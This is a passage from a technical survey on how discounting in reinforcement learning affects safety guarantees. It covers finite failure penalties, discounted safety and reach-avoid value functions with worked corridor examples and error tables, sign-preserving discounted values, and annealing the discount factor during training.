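Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe if there is a single number T_f such that the agent fails within T_f steps from every doomed state, whatever it does. The figures above don't contradict this theorem, because its condition excludes systems in which the delay N can be arbitrarily long.

Their formula for a sufficient penalty includes the factor 1/γ^(T_f), so the penalty grows as it does in the table. For a corridor with a reward of 0 in the safe set and 1 per step beyond the door, at γ = 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of 5.1 for T_f = 3 and 2.3 million for T_f = 1,000, so a sufficient penalty can be too large to use. These penalties are larger than γ^(−N) because the agent now earns a reward at every step of the slide.

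Many physical models do not meet the condition. For example, if a pencil is balanced almost upright, its tilt doubles at every step, and nothing can correct it, then halving the initial tilt adds one step before it falls, so there is no longest delay. If an agent can gain a point by an action that leads to failure after an arbitrarily long delay, no finite penalty is enough to deter it. Massiani and colleagues note this problem for models with smooth dynamics in continuous time. They argue that such models often predict unrealistically long delays near the edge of the safe set, so a bound on the delay may be reasonable in practice.

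The condition holds again on a discrete grid of states. In one of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, and they compute its values on a grid of 401 by 301 states with γ = 0.6. The penalty needed depends on the reward. When they reward the satellite only for reaching a safe equilibrium, any positive penalty is enough. When they reward it for being near the right altitude at any speed, some states from which failure is inevitable also earn reward, and the penalty has to be 111 when rewards are at most 1.

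Raising γ does not always reduce the penalty needed. If the agent loses points at every step it stays safe, a longer horizon also makes it count more of those losses. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses points until it reaches the far end, and takes one second to hit the floor if it drives off the edge. With their settings, the required penalty is about 4,400 when the discounting time constant is 0.1 seconds. It falls to 4.3 at 2 seconds and rises to 5.9 at 100 seconds.

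They suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, because this shortens the delay before the penalty. In the corridor, a penalty on entering cell 7 would work at any γ above zero, however long the slope. But the designer would need to know already which states lead to certain failure, and the calculation is usually meant to determine that.

Their proof also assumes that outcomes do not depend on chance, and it does not extend to objectives that tolerate some risk. They give an example with γ = 0.1 in which the agent can stay safe or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. Under a discounted risk limit of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty, the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value,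 including certain failure, so no penalty makes the 10% policy the unique best choice.

In practice, penalties often work well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods did better than some algorithms designed for constrained problems. This result is consistent with the formula if failure follows soon after the mistake, as when a walking robot stumbles. The benchmark is weaker evidence about systems where the consequences take thousands of steps to appear.

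### Goals that the agent never reaches

Discounting can also make an agent miss a goal that it could reach safely. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and the agent can step left or right. A step from state x costs x + 1, and stepping left from state 0 leaves the agent there. At the goal it can stop at no further cost.

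Walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Staying at state 0 costs 1 at every step for ever, so without discounting the total is infinite and walking is better. With discounting, staying costs only 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10, while the walk costs

1 + 2(0.9) + 3(0.9²) + 4(0.9³) + 5(0.9⁴) = 11.4.

The optimal discounted policy therefore stays at state 0 and never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.99, staying has a discounted cost of 100, so the agent walks to the goal. But if the row is longer, with the goal at state 15 and the costs rising in the same way, walking has a discounted cost of about 109, so the agent stays at state 0 again.

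Georgiev and colleagues prove a more general result. If an agent can reach the goal but can also cycle forever, then for some positive costs and some discount factor, the optimal policy never reaches the goal. The agent minimises the discounted cost exactly, so it is not making an error. They recommend dropping the discount factor in such problems and letting the agent stop at the goal at no cost, which keeps the total cost finite whenever the goal is reachable.

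A discounted limit on failure can accept an agent that always fails late, and discounting causes a similar difficulty when the constraint is on the probability of reaching a goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) shows that the probability of never reaching the goal equals the long-run average of a cost of 1 for each step spent away from it. This average is difficult to combine with an ordinary total cost, so the paper's method replaces it with a discounted approximation. Scaling the discounted cost by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1 and gives an agent that reaches the goal at step N a cost of 1 − γᴺ. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always reaches the goal at step 1,000 has an apparent failure probability of 99.996%, so a limit on this probability can reject it.

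## Does a discounted safety test call doomed states safe?

A discounted safety test can call a doomed state safe if the failure is far enough away. The standard discounted equation for the safety value can err only by being too optimistic. At γ = 0.99, it can give a positive value to a state from which failure is certain in 69 steps. A similar equation for reach-avoid objectives is too pessimistic and rules out goals that the agent could reach safely.

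The equation for the safety value comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, who used it to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. For a system without randomness it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

At γ = 1, this is the undiscounted equation. At a lower γ, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the present margin and the undiscounted right-hand side. Future values appear only in the second term, which is multiplied by γ, so the update is a contraction.

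*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the equation to random outcomes and an adversary. It determines the safe set from the sign of the value as γ approaches 1, but a method that relies on the contraction must keep γ below 1.

### The worst margin before a random stop

Under the survival reading of γ, the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. If it stops immediately, the worst margin so far is the present one, which gives the first term of the equation. If it continues, the worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst one still to come. So for a given policy the value is the expected worst margin up to a random stopping step K:

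V(s) = E[ min over t ≤ K of g(sₜ) ], where P(K = k) = (1 − γ)γᵏ.

This reading is exact when the margin takes only two values, as in the corridor. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove a version of it for an agent adapting to an unfamiliar task. They score each state 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it is a failure, so their discounted value is exactly the probability that the agent has not failed by the time the process stops.

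With margins of +1 and −1, the value is twice the agent's probability of surviving until the random stop, minus 1. A positive value therefore means that this probability is above one half, but the never-fail objective requires the agent to survive forever.

Stopping early can hide a failure but cannot create one, so the discounted value is never below the true one. A short proof also covers graded margins:

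1. Put the true safety value V into the right-hand side. By the undiscounted equation, the part multiplied by γ gives back V(s), so the result is (1 − γ)g(s) + γV(s).
2. The present margin g(s) is at least V(s), because V(s) is the worst margin from now on. The result is therefore at least V(s).
3. A higher guess never produces a lower result. Repeated updates that start from V can therefore only rise or stay level, and they converge to the discounted value.

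*λ-Reachability* uses the same argument for its own randomly stopped value.

A similar argument shows that raising γ never increases the discounted value. As γ rises, the set of states that pass the test shrinks towards the true safe set. If the equation is solved exactly, a negative value proves that a state is doomed, but a positive value does not prove that it is safe. An engineer who wants to certify safety needs a test that never passes a doomed state, even if it rejects some safe ones.

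### A longer slope behind the door

Suppose the slope in the corridor is longer, so that the pit is N steps away from the first cell beyond the door. The margin is +1 until the agent falls in and −1 from then on. The value of the pit is −1. One step before it, the value is (1 − γ) · 1 + γ · (−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each further step back turns a value V into 1 − γ + γV, so N steps before the pit

V = 1 − 2γᴺ.

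The true safety value is −1 everywhere on the slope. The discounted value becomes positive once γᴺ falls below one half.

| Steps to the pit, N | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.94 | −0.994 | −0.9994 |
| 50 | −0.21 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| 100 | 0.27 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.26 | −0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.26 |
| First N with a positive value | 69 | 693 | 6,932 |

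The last row matches the number of steps that hold half the weight of a discounted sum, about 69% of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, a state 69 steps from certain failure passes the test, so passing doesn't guarantee even about 100 steps of safety.

The error matters most when a system uses the sign of the value to decide whether to allow an action. An agent that picks the action with the highest exact value still stays out of the slope, because staying in cell 6 has a value of 1 and going through the door has a lower value. But many systems use the value as a safety filter. Another policy, perhaps one trained for reward, chooses the actions, and the filter overrides it only if the next state has a negative value.

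With γ = 0.99 and the pit 100 steps beyond the door, the first cell of the slope has a value of 0.27, so the filter lets the agent in. The value turns negative 32 steps later, when the agent is 68 steps from the pit. The filter then correctly raises an alarm, but no action can keep the agent out of the pit.

If the pit is 1,000 steps away, the exact values of staying and of going through the door differ by less than 0.0001, so a small approximation error can reverse even the ranking of the two actions.

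### The size of the margin matters too

The never-fail objective depends only on the sign of the margin, and so does the sign of the true safety value. An engineer can multiply all negative margins by 100 without changing which states are safe. The discounted test does depend on such choices. If the margin is a before the failure and −b from then on, the value is

V = a − (a + b)γᴺ,

which is positive when N exceeds ln(1 + b/a) / −ln γ. At γ = 0.99 and a = 1, a doomed state passes from 69 steps away if b = 1, but from only 10 steps away if b = 0.1. This can easily happen when the margin is a physical distance, because a robot may spend most of its time a metre from any obstacle and fail by overlapping one by ten centimetres.

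Making failure look worse by raising b lengthens the period that the test covers, but only in proportion to the logarithm of b. Changing the limit on discounted cost has a similar logarithmic effect. With b = 100, a doomed state passes the test if failure is at least 460 steps away.

Graded margins also make the equation more optimistic than the random-stop reading suggests. The equation takes the smaller of the present margin and the average later worst margin. To match the random-stop reading, it would have to take the smaller margin for each possible stopping time and then average. Suppose the agent starts in a narrow spot with a margin of 0.1, then has a margin of 1 until it fails with a margin of −1 at step N. At γ = 0.99, the expected worst margin up to a random stop is negative for every N up to 238, but the equation gives a positive value from N = 70 onward. In the expectation, no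 run can score above 0.1 because every run includes the narrow spot. The equation applies that cap only after averaging, so scores of 1 from runs that stop before the failure can offset scores of −1 from runs that reach it.

### Discounting the margin itself

Akametalu and colleagues had proposed a different form a year earlier. They explain why simply multiplying the margin at step t by γᵗ and taking the minimum over time doesn't do what a discount should. Discounting is meant to make later events matter less, but multiplying a positive margin by γᵗ moves it towards zero, which makes it look worse. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 at step 100 becomes 0.37, which is lower than a margin of 0.5 today, so the later, safer moment would set the minimum. A run with a margin of 1 for ever would score zero.

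This is why they subtract the constant L, which no margin exceeds, before discounting and add it back afterwards:

Z(s) = L + max over policies of ( min over t of γᵗ(g(sₜ) − L) ).

In the corridor, with L = 1, the shifted margins are 0 before the pit and −2 in it. The minimum discounted margin is −2γᴺ, and adding L back gives 1 − 2γᴺ, the same value as before.

The two forms can differ elsewhere because the one from Akametalu and colleagues also depends on L, which they say is usually the largest absolute margin in the region they compute. Suppose a distant open area raises L to 10 while the margin in the corridor is still 1. The value on the slope becomes the smaller of 1 and 10 − 11γᴺ, so at γ = 0.99 a doomed state just 10 steps from failure passes the test. In the equation of Fisac and colleagues, margins in states the agent never reaches have no effect.

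Akametalu and colleagues prove that Z is never below the true safety value, so every state it classifies as doomed is doomed, but it may classify some doomed states as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses a form that keeps the sign exact and also describes Z as an approximation.

A stricter threshold can make the test conservative. Suppose every doomed state leads to failure within T steps, whatever the agent does. At the moment of failure the margin is below zero, so the shifted margin is below −L, and its discounted value is below −γᵀL. The value of a doomed state is therefore at most

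L(1 − γᵀ),

and any state with a higher value is safe. Akametalu and colleagues tried both thresholds on their point mass in a box, for which they knew the exact safe set. The threshold of zero gave a set that was too large, and the stricter one gave a set that was too small. A discount rate half as high brought both sets closer to the exact one.

The stricter threshold requires knowing T, the same bound on the delay before failure that makes a finite penalty sufficient in the theorem of Massiani and colleagues. The threshold is also very high when T is large. For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and L = 1, it is 0.99996, so a state with a margin of 0.9 would fail the test even if the agent could stay there for ever. A doomed state 1,000 steps from the pit has a value of 0.99991, so the calculation would have to be accurate to a few hundred-thousandths to show that the state falls below the threshold.

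### Reach-avoid objectives err the other way

Hsu and colleagues apply the same random stop to the reach-avoid objective. With a target margin h(s) that is positive inside the target, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · min{ h(s), g(s) } + γ · min{ g(s), max{ h(s), max over actions a of V(s′) } }.

The first term is the score if the process stops now, which is positive only if the agent is already in the target and has not failed. The second term is the undiscounted equation, in which the agent can count its current position as the arrival or continue.

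Here a run that stops before reaching the target scores as a failure, even if it would have arrived safely a step later. In the never-fail equation, the same discount produces the opposite error, because a run that stops before failing scores as a success.

Consider a corridor without a pit, with a target N steps away. The safety margin is 1 everywhere, and the target margin is 1 in the target and −1 outside it. The value in the target is 1. Each step back turns a value V into γV − (1 − γ), so N steps from the target

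V = 2γᴺ − 1.

This is the earlier formula with its sign reversed. At γ = 0.99, the test counts a target 68 steps away as reachable but not one 69 steps away, although the agent could safely walk to either. The test may reject a mission the agent could complete, but it does not approve an impossible one.

Their Theorem 1 makes this general. Let the computed set at γ contain the states whose discounted value is not negative. The theorem has two parts:

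- If γ₁ ≤ γ₂ < 1, the computed set at γ₁ lies inside the computed set at γ₂. Every computed set also lies inside the true reach-avoid set.
- As γ approaches 1, the computed set approaches the true one, provided that the true set has a non-empty interior and the undiscounted value is nowhere locally constant where it equals zero.

The first part comes from comparing the two terms in the equation. Stopping now gives min{h, g}. Continuing gives min{g, max{h, best next V}}, which is never lower, because the agent can still count its present position as the arrival. Hsu and colleagues check this for four orderings of the two margins and the next value. The terms are equal in two of them, and continuing is better in the other two. Raising γ moves weight from the stopping term to the continuing term, so it never lowers the value. A state that passes at γ₁ therefore also passes at γ₂ and in the limit,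 where the value is the true one.

The second part needs its conditions because two functions can be close while the sets where they are positive are far apart. If the true value were exactly zero over a whole region, the discounted value could be slightly below zero throughout it at every γ, and the computed set would always miss the region. The conditions ensure that every state in the true set has another state close to it with a strictly positive value. Once γ is high enough that the discounted value differs from the true one by less than that positive value, the computed set includes the second state. Hsu and colleagues measure closeness with the Hausdorff distance, which here is the greatest distance from any state in the true set to the nearest state in the computed one. The theorem does not give the γ needed for a given distance.

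They point out that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee. But a designer can sometimes turn a never-fail problem into a reach-avoid one by choosing a target set where the agent is known to be able to stay safe forever. In the original ten-cell corridor, cell 1 is such a set. At γ = 0.99, cells 1 to 6 correctly pass the reach-avoid test and cells 7 to 9 correctly fail it. If the safe part of the corridor were 100 cells long, the test would reject the safe cells farthest from the target, but it still wouldn't approve any doomed state.

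### Neural networks can err in both directions

These errors are reliably one-sided only when the equation is solved exactly. Hsu and colleagues first tested their equation on a particle that moves upwards at a fixed speed and can steer only sideways past three obstacles. Using a table of values, they found that the computed set started close around the target and grew as γ rose, but always stayed inside the true set. When they used a neural network instead, the computed set was mostly inside the true set, with some errors near the boundary.

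The errors were larger in the other tests. Two of these used a car that drives at a constant speed, controls only its steering, and has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. Besides false successes, the network produced false failures, predicting failure when the learned policy succeeded.

| Task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
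| Car with a low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker and defender, two cars | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The rates come from comparing the sign of the network's value at a state with the outcome of simulating the learned policy from that state. For the two-car game, Hsu and colleagues did this for about 11 million starting states, with runs of 100 steps. They do not state whether the percentages are shares of the predicted successes or of the failed runs.

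A false success does not necessarily contradict the theorem's one-sidedness, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy and the simulation runs the learned one. Some of these states may be in the true reach-avoid set, but the learned policy isn't good enough to reach the target from them. The distinction matters little to a user, who will run the learned policy.

The discount also gave almost no protection against errors in the network. The car experiments used a fixed γ of 0.9999. With that γ and margins of +1 and −1, the exact equation would reject a safe target only if it were at least 6,932 steps away. In the lander and game experiments, γ rose during training to 0.999999, which extends that distance to about 693,000 steps. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value understates the true one by less, so a smaller learning error can turn a negative value positive.

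Learning errors can add to the optimism that discounting causes in the never-fail equation. *λ-Reachability* tested the equation of Fisac and colleagues on simulated humanoid robots, with γ ending at 0.99. Among states from which the robot later fell or was hit, the learned value classified 49% as safe on flat ground, 60% on rough ground and 60% in a task with moving obstacles.

Discounting probably explains only a small part of this. The paper's proposed method also uses a random stop, but it learns from many steps at a time, and its error rates were 0.2%, 6.5% and 6.1%. When the researchers limited it to one step at a time, the rates rose to between 47% and 60%. They attribute the errors to slow learning, because a one-step update passes information about a failure back by only one step, and training lasted just 2,000 updates.

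When Hsu and colleagues replaced the network's predictions for the cars with simulated outcomes, the false-success rate had to be zero, because with an exact simulator the real run repeats the simulated one. The false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%, because the learned policy misses the target from some states where a better policy would reach it.

A filter can apply the same check while the car is driving. Before each action, it simulates what would follow. If the car would leave the set of states from which the learned policy succeeds, that policy takes over.

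The check is weaker when the outcome depends on an opponent. In the two-car game, a simulated run shows only what happens against the defender's learned policy. Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacker had succeeded in simulation and searched 59,049 sequences of defender actions for a better reply. In 33% of these states, the defender could have stopped the attacker. In one example, the learned defender chased the attacker when it could have won by blocking the way to the target.

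## Can the future be discounted without changing which states count as safe?

Discounting the future doesn't change which states count as safe when the objective is reach-avoid. Multiplying the margin at step t by γᵗ shrinks it but keeps its sign, so the states with a positive value are exactly those from which the agent can reach the target without failing. For a never-fail objective, the same method gives every safe state a value of exactly zero. States from which failure is unavoidable still have negative values, but any error in the calculation makes it impossible to confirm that a value is exactly zero.

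### Smaller margins with the same sign

The equations in Fisac et al. and Hsu et al. average the present margin with later ones, so a positive margin can outweigh a negative one, or the reverse. Discounting each margin separately preserves its sign. At γ = 0.99, for example, a margin of −1 at step 100 becomes −0.37.

With this kind of discounting, the reach-avoid value of Tabbara and colleagues is

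V(s) = max over policies and times t of min{ γᵗh(sₜ), min over τ ≤ t of γ^τ g(s_τ) },

where h is the target margin and g the safety margin. At γ = 1, this is the undiscounted value, which is positive exactly when some policy reaches the target without failing first. A lower γ multiplies finitely many margins by positive numbers and changes none of their signs, so the set of states with a positive value is the same for every γ above 0.

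The Bellman equation is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ h(s), γ · max over actions a of V(s′) } }.

In V(s′), time is counted from the next state, so every later margin is one step further from s than from s′. The single factor γ accounts for that extra step. It also makes the update a contraction, as in the earlier equations, because it multiplies the only term that depends on the guess.

In the corridor without a pit, a state N steps from the target now has the value γᴺ, which is positive for every N. By contrast, the equation of Hsu and colleagues rejects targets 69 or more steps away at γ = 0.99.

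Li, Lee and colleagues introduced the value function in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They prove that it gives the exact reach-avoid set and a contraction even if an adversary disturbs the system at every step. Their theorem includes γ = 0, but in that case only the target itself has a positive value. For continuous time, El-Hajj and colleagues credit Choi and colleagues with the control barrier-value function, a discounted value that keeps the exact set. It connects reachability with control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system inside a safe set while it runs.

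Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated constant-speed car that must steer around an obstacle to a target. They used γ = 0.96, an effective horizon of only 25 steps, and a grid of 1,728,000 cells. Their algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the value in each cell. After 71 sweeps, it had proved that the car could reach the target safely from 983,988 cells and could not from 458,296. They then simulated a run from one random state in each cell proved safe, and every run reached the target safely. The classification was similar at γ = 1 and at the other values they tried above 0.8, as long as they continued until successive sweeps differed by at most 10⁻⁸, since the algorithm could prove less with looser tolerances.

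The discounted value also limits how long the best run can take to reach the target. If no target margin exceeds h_max, a run that arrives at step t scores at most γᵗh_max, so the best run from a state with value V arrives within ln(V/h_max)/ln γ steps. For V = 0.5, h_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 68 steps. At γ = 1, the value gives no such limit.

### Why safe states get a value of zero

A reach-avoid run can stop counting when it arrives, but a never-fail run has no last step. The corresponding value is

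V(s) = max over policies of ( min over all t ≥ 0 of γᵗg(sₜ) ).

Since the margins are bounded, γᵗg(sₜ) approaches zero as t grows, however far the agent stays from failure. So no state has a positive value, and a state that is safe forever has a value of exactly 0 (strictly, the limit of the discounted margins rather than their minimum). In the corridor, cells 1 to 6 have the value 0, and a doomed cell N steps from the pit has the value −γᴺ. Li and colleagues prove the general result by setting the target margin to −1 everywhere, so there is no target to reach.

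The classification is exact in theory, but numerical methods cannot use it to prove that a state is safe. Such a proof needs a lower bound on the state's value that rules out every negative number. Since a safe state's true value is 0, the bound would have to be exactly 0, with no allowance for error from a coarse grid, rounding or stopping early. Proving that a state is doomed is easier, since any upper bound below zero is enough.

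Stopping value iteration early can also make doomed cells look safe. If the iteration starts from the margins, then after k sweeps the estimate is γᵏ for safe cells and for every doomed cell more than k steps from the pit. A positive estimate therefore shows only that the agent can avoid failure for k steps.

Accepting slightly negative values does not solve the problem. With margins of +1 and −1, the value −γᴺ is the negative of Massiani and colleagues' discounted risk, so a rule that accepts values down to −0.01 allows the same late failures as the 1% limit on discounted cost. Akametalu and colleagues subtract a constant before discounting, which keeps the values of safe states away from zero but can give a doomed state a positive value.

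For these reasons, Tabbara and colleagues set γ = 1 when the objective is only to avoid failure. The corridor's values are then +1 and −1 again, so moderate errors do not change the sign. Their calculation starts from the margins rather than an arbitrary guess, and it ends after finitely many sweeps because each update takes its value from a finite list.

### A reachability-preserving operator at zero

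El-Hajj and colleagues present a discounted operator and prove that it has a single fixed point and preserves the set of states that can reach a target. The second result depends on how one treats the value 0. With signs converted so that the target margin is positive inside the target, their value is the largest discounted target margin that the agent can achieve. If the agent can never reach the target, every margin is negative, but discounting brings later ones arbitrarily close to zero, so the value over an infinite horizon is 0.

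At one point, the paper equates the reachable states with those whose value is at least 0. Over an infinite horizon, that rule would count every state as reachable. The proof covers only values strictly above 0, and the claim is correct if the rule is changed to match. Over a finite horizon, unreachable states have negative values, but these can be tiny. With a target margin of −1 outside the target and γ = 0.99, the value of an unreachable state over 1,000 steps is about −0.00004.

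The avoidance problem has been described as entirely analogous to the reaching problem, and the mathematics does carry over. In reaching, a clearly positive value proves that the agent can succeed, and zero means that it cannot. But in avoidance the safe states are the ones with value zero, so a value of zero has to prove safety.

The same thing happens when the value is a sum. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, effectively give the agent a reward while it is inside the target and nothing elsewhere. The discounted total is positive if the agent can reach the target and exactly 0 if it cannot. Standard reinforcement learning can estimate this total directly, an advantage over a worst-moment value. But if the target is a failure set and the reward becomes a penalty, safe states again have a total of exactly 0.

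### How small the values become

For a reach-avoid objective, the sign of the value is exact at any γ, but the value has to be computed accurately enough to determine its sign. At γ = 0.99, a target with margin 1 that is 1,000 steps away gives a value of 0.00004. A neural network with a typical error of 0.001 cannot reliably distinguish this from zero. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, γᴺ rounds to zero after about 10,000 steps.

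The accuracy needed follows from the earlier bound on lasting errors. If each update is off by at most ε, the value can be off by ε/(1 − γ). The sign is sure to be right if this is less than γᴺ, so the largest safe error per update is

ε = (1 − γ)γᴺ.

| Steps to the target, N | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 0.00009 |
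| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00004 |

The tolerance is greatest when γ = N/(N + 1), which makes the effective horizon N + 1 steps. A lower γ shrinks the value too much, and a higher one lets errors accumulate. At the best γ, the tolerance is about 0.37/N, so it falls in inverse proportion to the distance rather than exponentially. But choosing this γ requires knowing roughly how long the task takes.

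Tabbara and colleagues have a similar bound for their grids. In a system that stays inside the grid, the error is at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), where ε is now half the width of a cell and L is the steepest slope of the margins. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a positive result for a target 1,000 steps away would take cells with a half-width of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Their refinement algorithm saves memory by splitting only the cells it has not classified, but it still ran out on a system with five state variables.

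Guaranteeing a smooth value function can require a low γ. Li and colleagues prove that their value function has no jumps, and is no steeper than the margins, if γL_f < 1, where L_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. They expect a neural network to learn such a function more easily. But if the distance between nearby states can grow by 5% per step, the condition requires γ below 0.952, or an effective horizon of at most 21 steps. At γ = 0.95, a target 1,000 steps away has a value of 5 × 10⁻²³. For the falling pencil, whose tilt doubles at every step, γ would have to be below one half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a value function can be smooth at a higher γ.

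Li and colleagues adapt conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the learned values, to prevent a network from overestimating safety. Their version subtracts a constant λ at each update. They prove that the resulting value lies between V − λ/(1 − γ) and V − λ, so an exact solution never approves a state that should fail. But with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it also rejects every target with margin 1 that is N ≥ 459 steps away, because γᴺ is then below λ.

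### Turning avoidance into arrival

Sign-preserving discounting works better when the designer makes a known safe set the target. If cell 1 is the target in the corridor with 100 safe cells, then at γ = 0.99 cell 100 has a value of 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. It therefore passes, whereas it fails under the equation of Hsu and colleagues. A safe state still has a value of 0 if the agent cannot reach the target from it. In the spaceship example, state 3 would fail if the target were state 1, because the ship cannot climb back.

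Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use this approach to train a backup policy. They start with a small region around an equilibrium, the base set, where they can prove that a simple controller keeps the system safe. Their discounted safe-arrival value is

- γᴺ if the backup policy reaches the base set in N steps without failing, and
- 0 if it fails first or never arrives.

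In a system without randomness, the value is positive exactly when the policy succeeds. Maximising it favours policies that succeed over those that fail, and the fastest among those that succeed. A crash and wandering safely for ever get the same value, but a backup policy is useful here only if it reaches its goal.

The safety guarantee holds however inaccurately a network learns these values. While the system runs, a safety layer uses a known model to simulate the backup policy over a fixed period, then adjusts the proposed action so that a safe return to the base set remains possible. If learning produces a poor backup policy, fewer states qualify as safe, but the layer still excludes any state from which the simulated return fails.

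Yun and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-rotor drone that tried to follow a loop extending above a height limit. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. All 10,000 test flights stayed below the limit, but none did when the researchers removed the safety layer after training. In a lane-keeping task, with more time allowed for the return, the certified set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section they checked.

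### When success depends on chance

When outcomes are random, the sign of the safe-arrival value shows only whether success is possible. Its size depends on both the probability of success and the time it takes. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a 40% chance of arriving on the next step, and otherwise failing, has a value of 0.40, while a policy that is certain to arrive in 100 steps has a value of only 0.37.

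Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent to reach its target safely with at least a chosen probability p, at the lowest cost. They scale the margins by a constant M. If a policy's value V is positive (in the signs used here), they prove that

P(success) ≥ V/M.

This certified probability is a valid lower bound, but it can be far below the true probability of success. A run that succeeds after T steps adds γᵀ to it instead of 1. At γ = 0.999, the value used in the experiments, a policy that is certain to succeed in 1,000 steps has a certified probability of 37%. At γ = 0.99 it would be 0.004%. Even at 0.999, the bound cannot certify a 50% chance of success if every successful run takes 693 steps or more.

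They correct for this with a compensation factor, the average discount among successful runs:

φ = E[ γᵀ | success ].

Dividing V/M by φ gives the corrected estimate. In the simplest version of their equation, where arrival scores 1 and failure scores 0, V/M is exactly φ times the probability of success, so dividing by the exact φ would give the true probability.

In practice, a second network has to estimate φ. It is trained only on successful runs, after each of which the target for every state the agent visited is γ raised to the number of steps that remained. If the network estimates φ as 0.3 when the true value is 0.4, the corrected probability is a third too high, so Pan and colleagues use the estimate to guide training and do not treat it as a certified bound.

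The training equation differs in two ways. It gives failure a score of −1, and it includes a term that varies with the state outside the target, which gives the agent some guidance before it first reaches the target. The negative score makes the bound more conservative. If the next step has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, the certified probability is 0.6γ. The compensation factor removes the γ but leaves the estimate at 60%.

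On FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery ice, the uncorrected estimates were much lower than the true probabilities, and the compensation factor brought them much closer. On simulated robots, the factor also led to policies that had lower costs and still reached the target often enough.

The other change to the equation also had a large effect. The table shows how often the agent reached its target with each version after the same amount of training. Both versions used the compensation factor, so the difference comes from the training equation.

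| Task | Simple equation | Equation with added guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopping robot (Hopper) | 32% | 94% |
| Moving to a point | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47% | 88% |

With p = 0.5 and random noise added to the hopper's actions, the full method had an average cost of 43, compared with 57 to 107 for five other methods. When Pan and colleagues set p to 0, the robot barely moved, so costs stayed low but it rarely reached the target. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 worked well, but values of 0.8 and above raised the cost sharply while improving success only slightly.

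## Does raising the discount factor during training restore the guarantee?

Raising the discount factor γ during training (annealing) restores the guarantee only if γ reaches 1 and the method still works at that value. Perdomo and colleagues proved this for controllers of linear systems. In published work on safety learning, γ usually stops short of 1, and the exact solution then makes the same errors as if training had used the final γ throughout.

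### Starting low and raising γ

Annealing has three steps:

1. Solve the problem at a low γ, such as 0.8.
2. Raise γ and use the old solution as the starting guess for the new problem.
3. Repeat until γ reaches its final value.

The early stages are easier because they rely less on the agent's own estimates. In Fisac and colleagues' equation, a share 1 − γ of each training target is the current margin, which doesn't have to be estimated. That share is 20% at γ = 0.8 but 1% at γ = 0.99. Errors also build up less when γ is low.

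Hsu and colleagues publish the schedule they used for the lunar lander and the two-car game. After x of T training updates,

γ = min{ 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^⌊20x/T⌋, 0.999999 },

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. So γ starts at 0.8, and its distance from 1 halves after every twentieth of the training. The effective horizon doubles from 5 steps to 10, 20 and so on, and stays at a million steps for the last tenth. They report that starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that the network then learned the values badly. But they trained the car controllers at a fixed γ of 0.9999, after first fitting the network to the margins, so a good starting guess can sometimes replace annealing. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) also found that discounted reachability may converge slowly unless someone tunes the discount carefully.

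Annealing saves little computation when the values are stored in a table. On a long slope in the corridor, halving 1 − γ changes the value of a doomed state by at most about 0.5, whereas an arbitrary guess between −1 and 1 can be wrong by 2. By the contraction bound, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 from the old solution takes about a quarter fewer sweeps than starting from an arbitrary guess. But the earlier stages together take about as long as the last one, so annealing takes more sweeps in total. It mainly helps neural networks, which may never recover from bad early targets.

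### What remains lost when γ stops below 1

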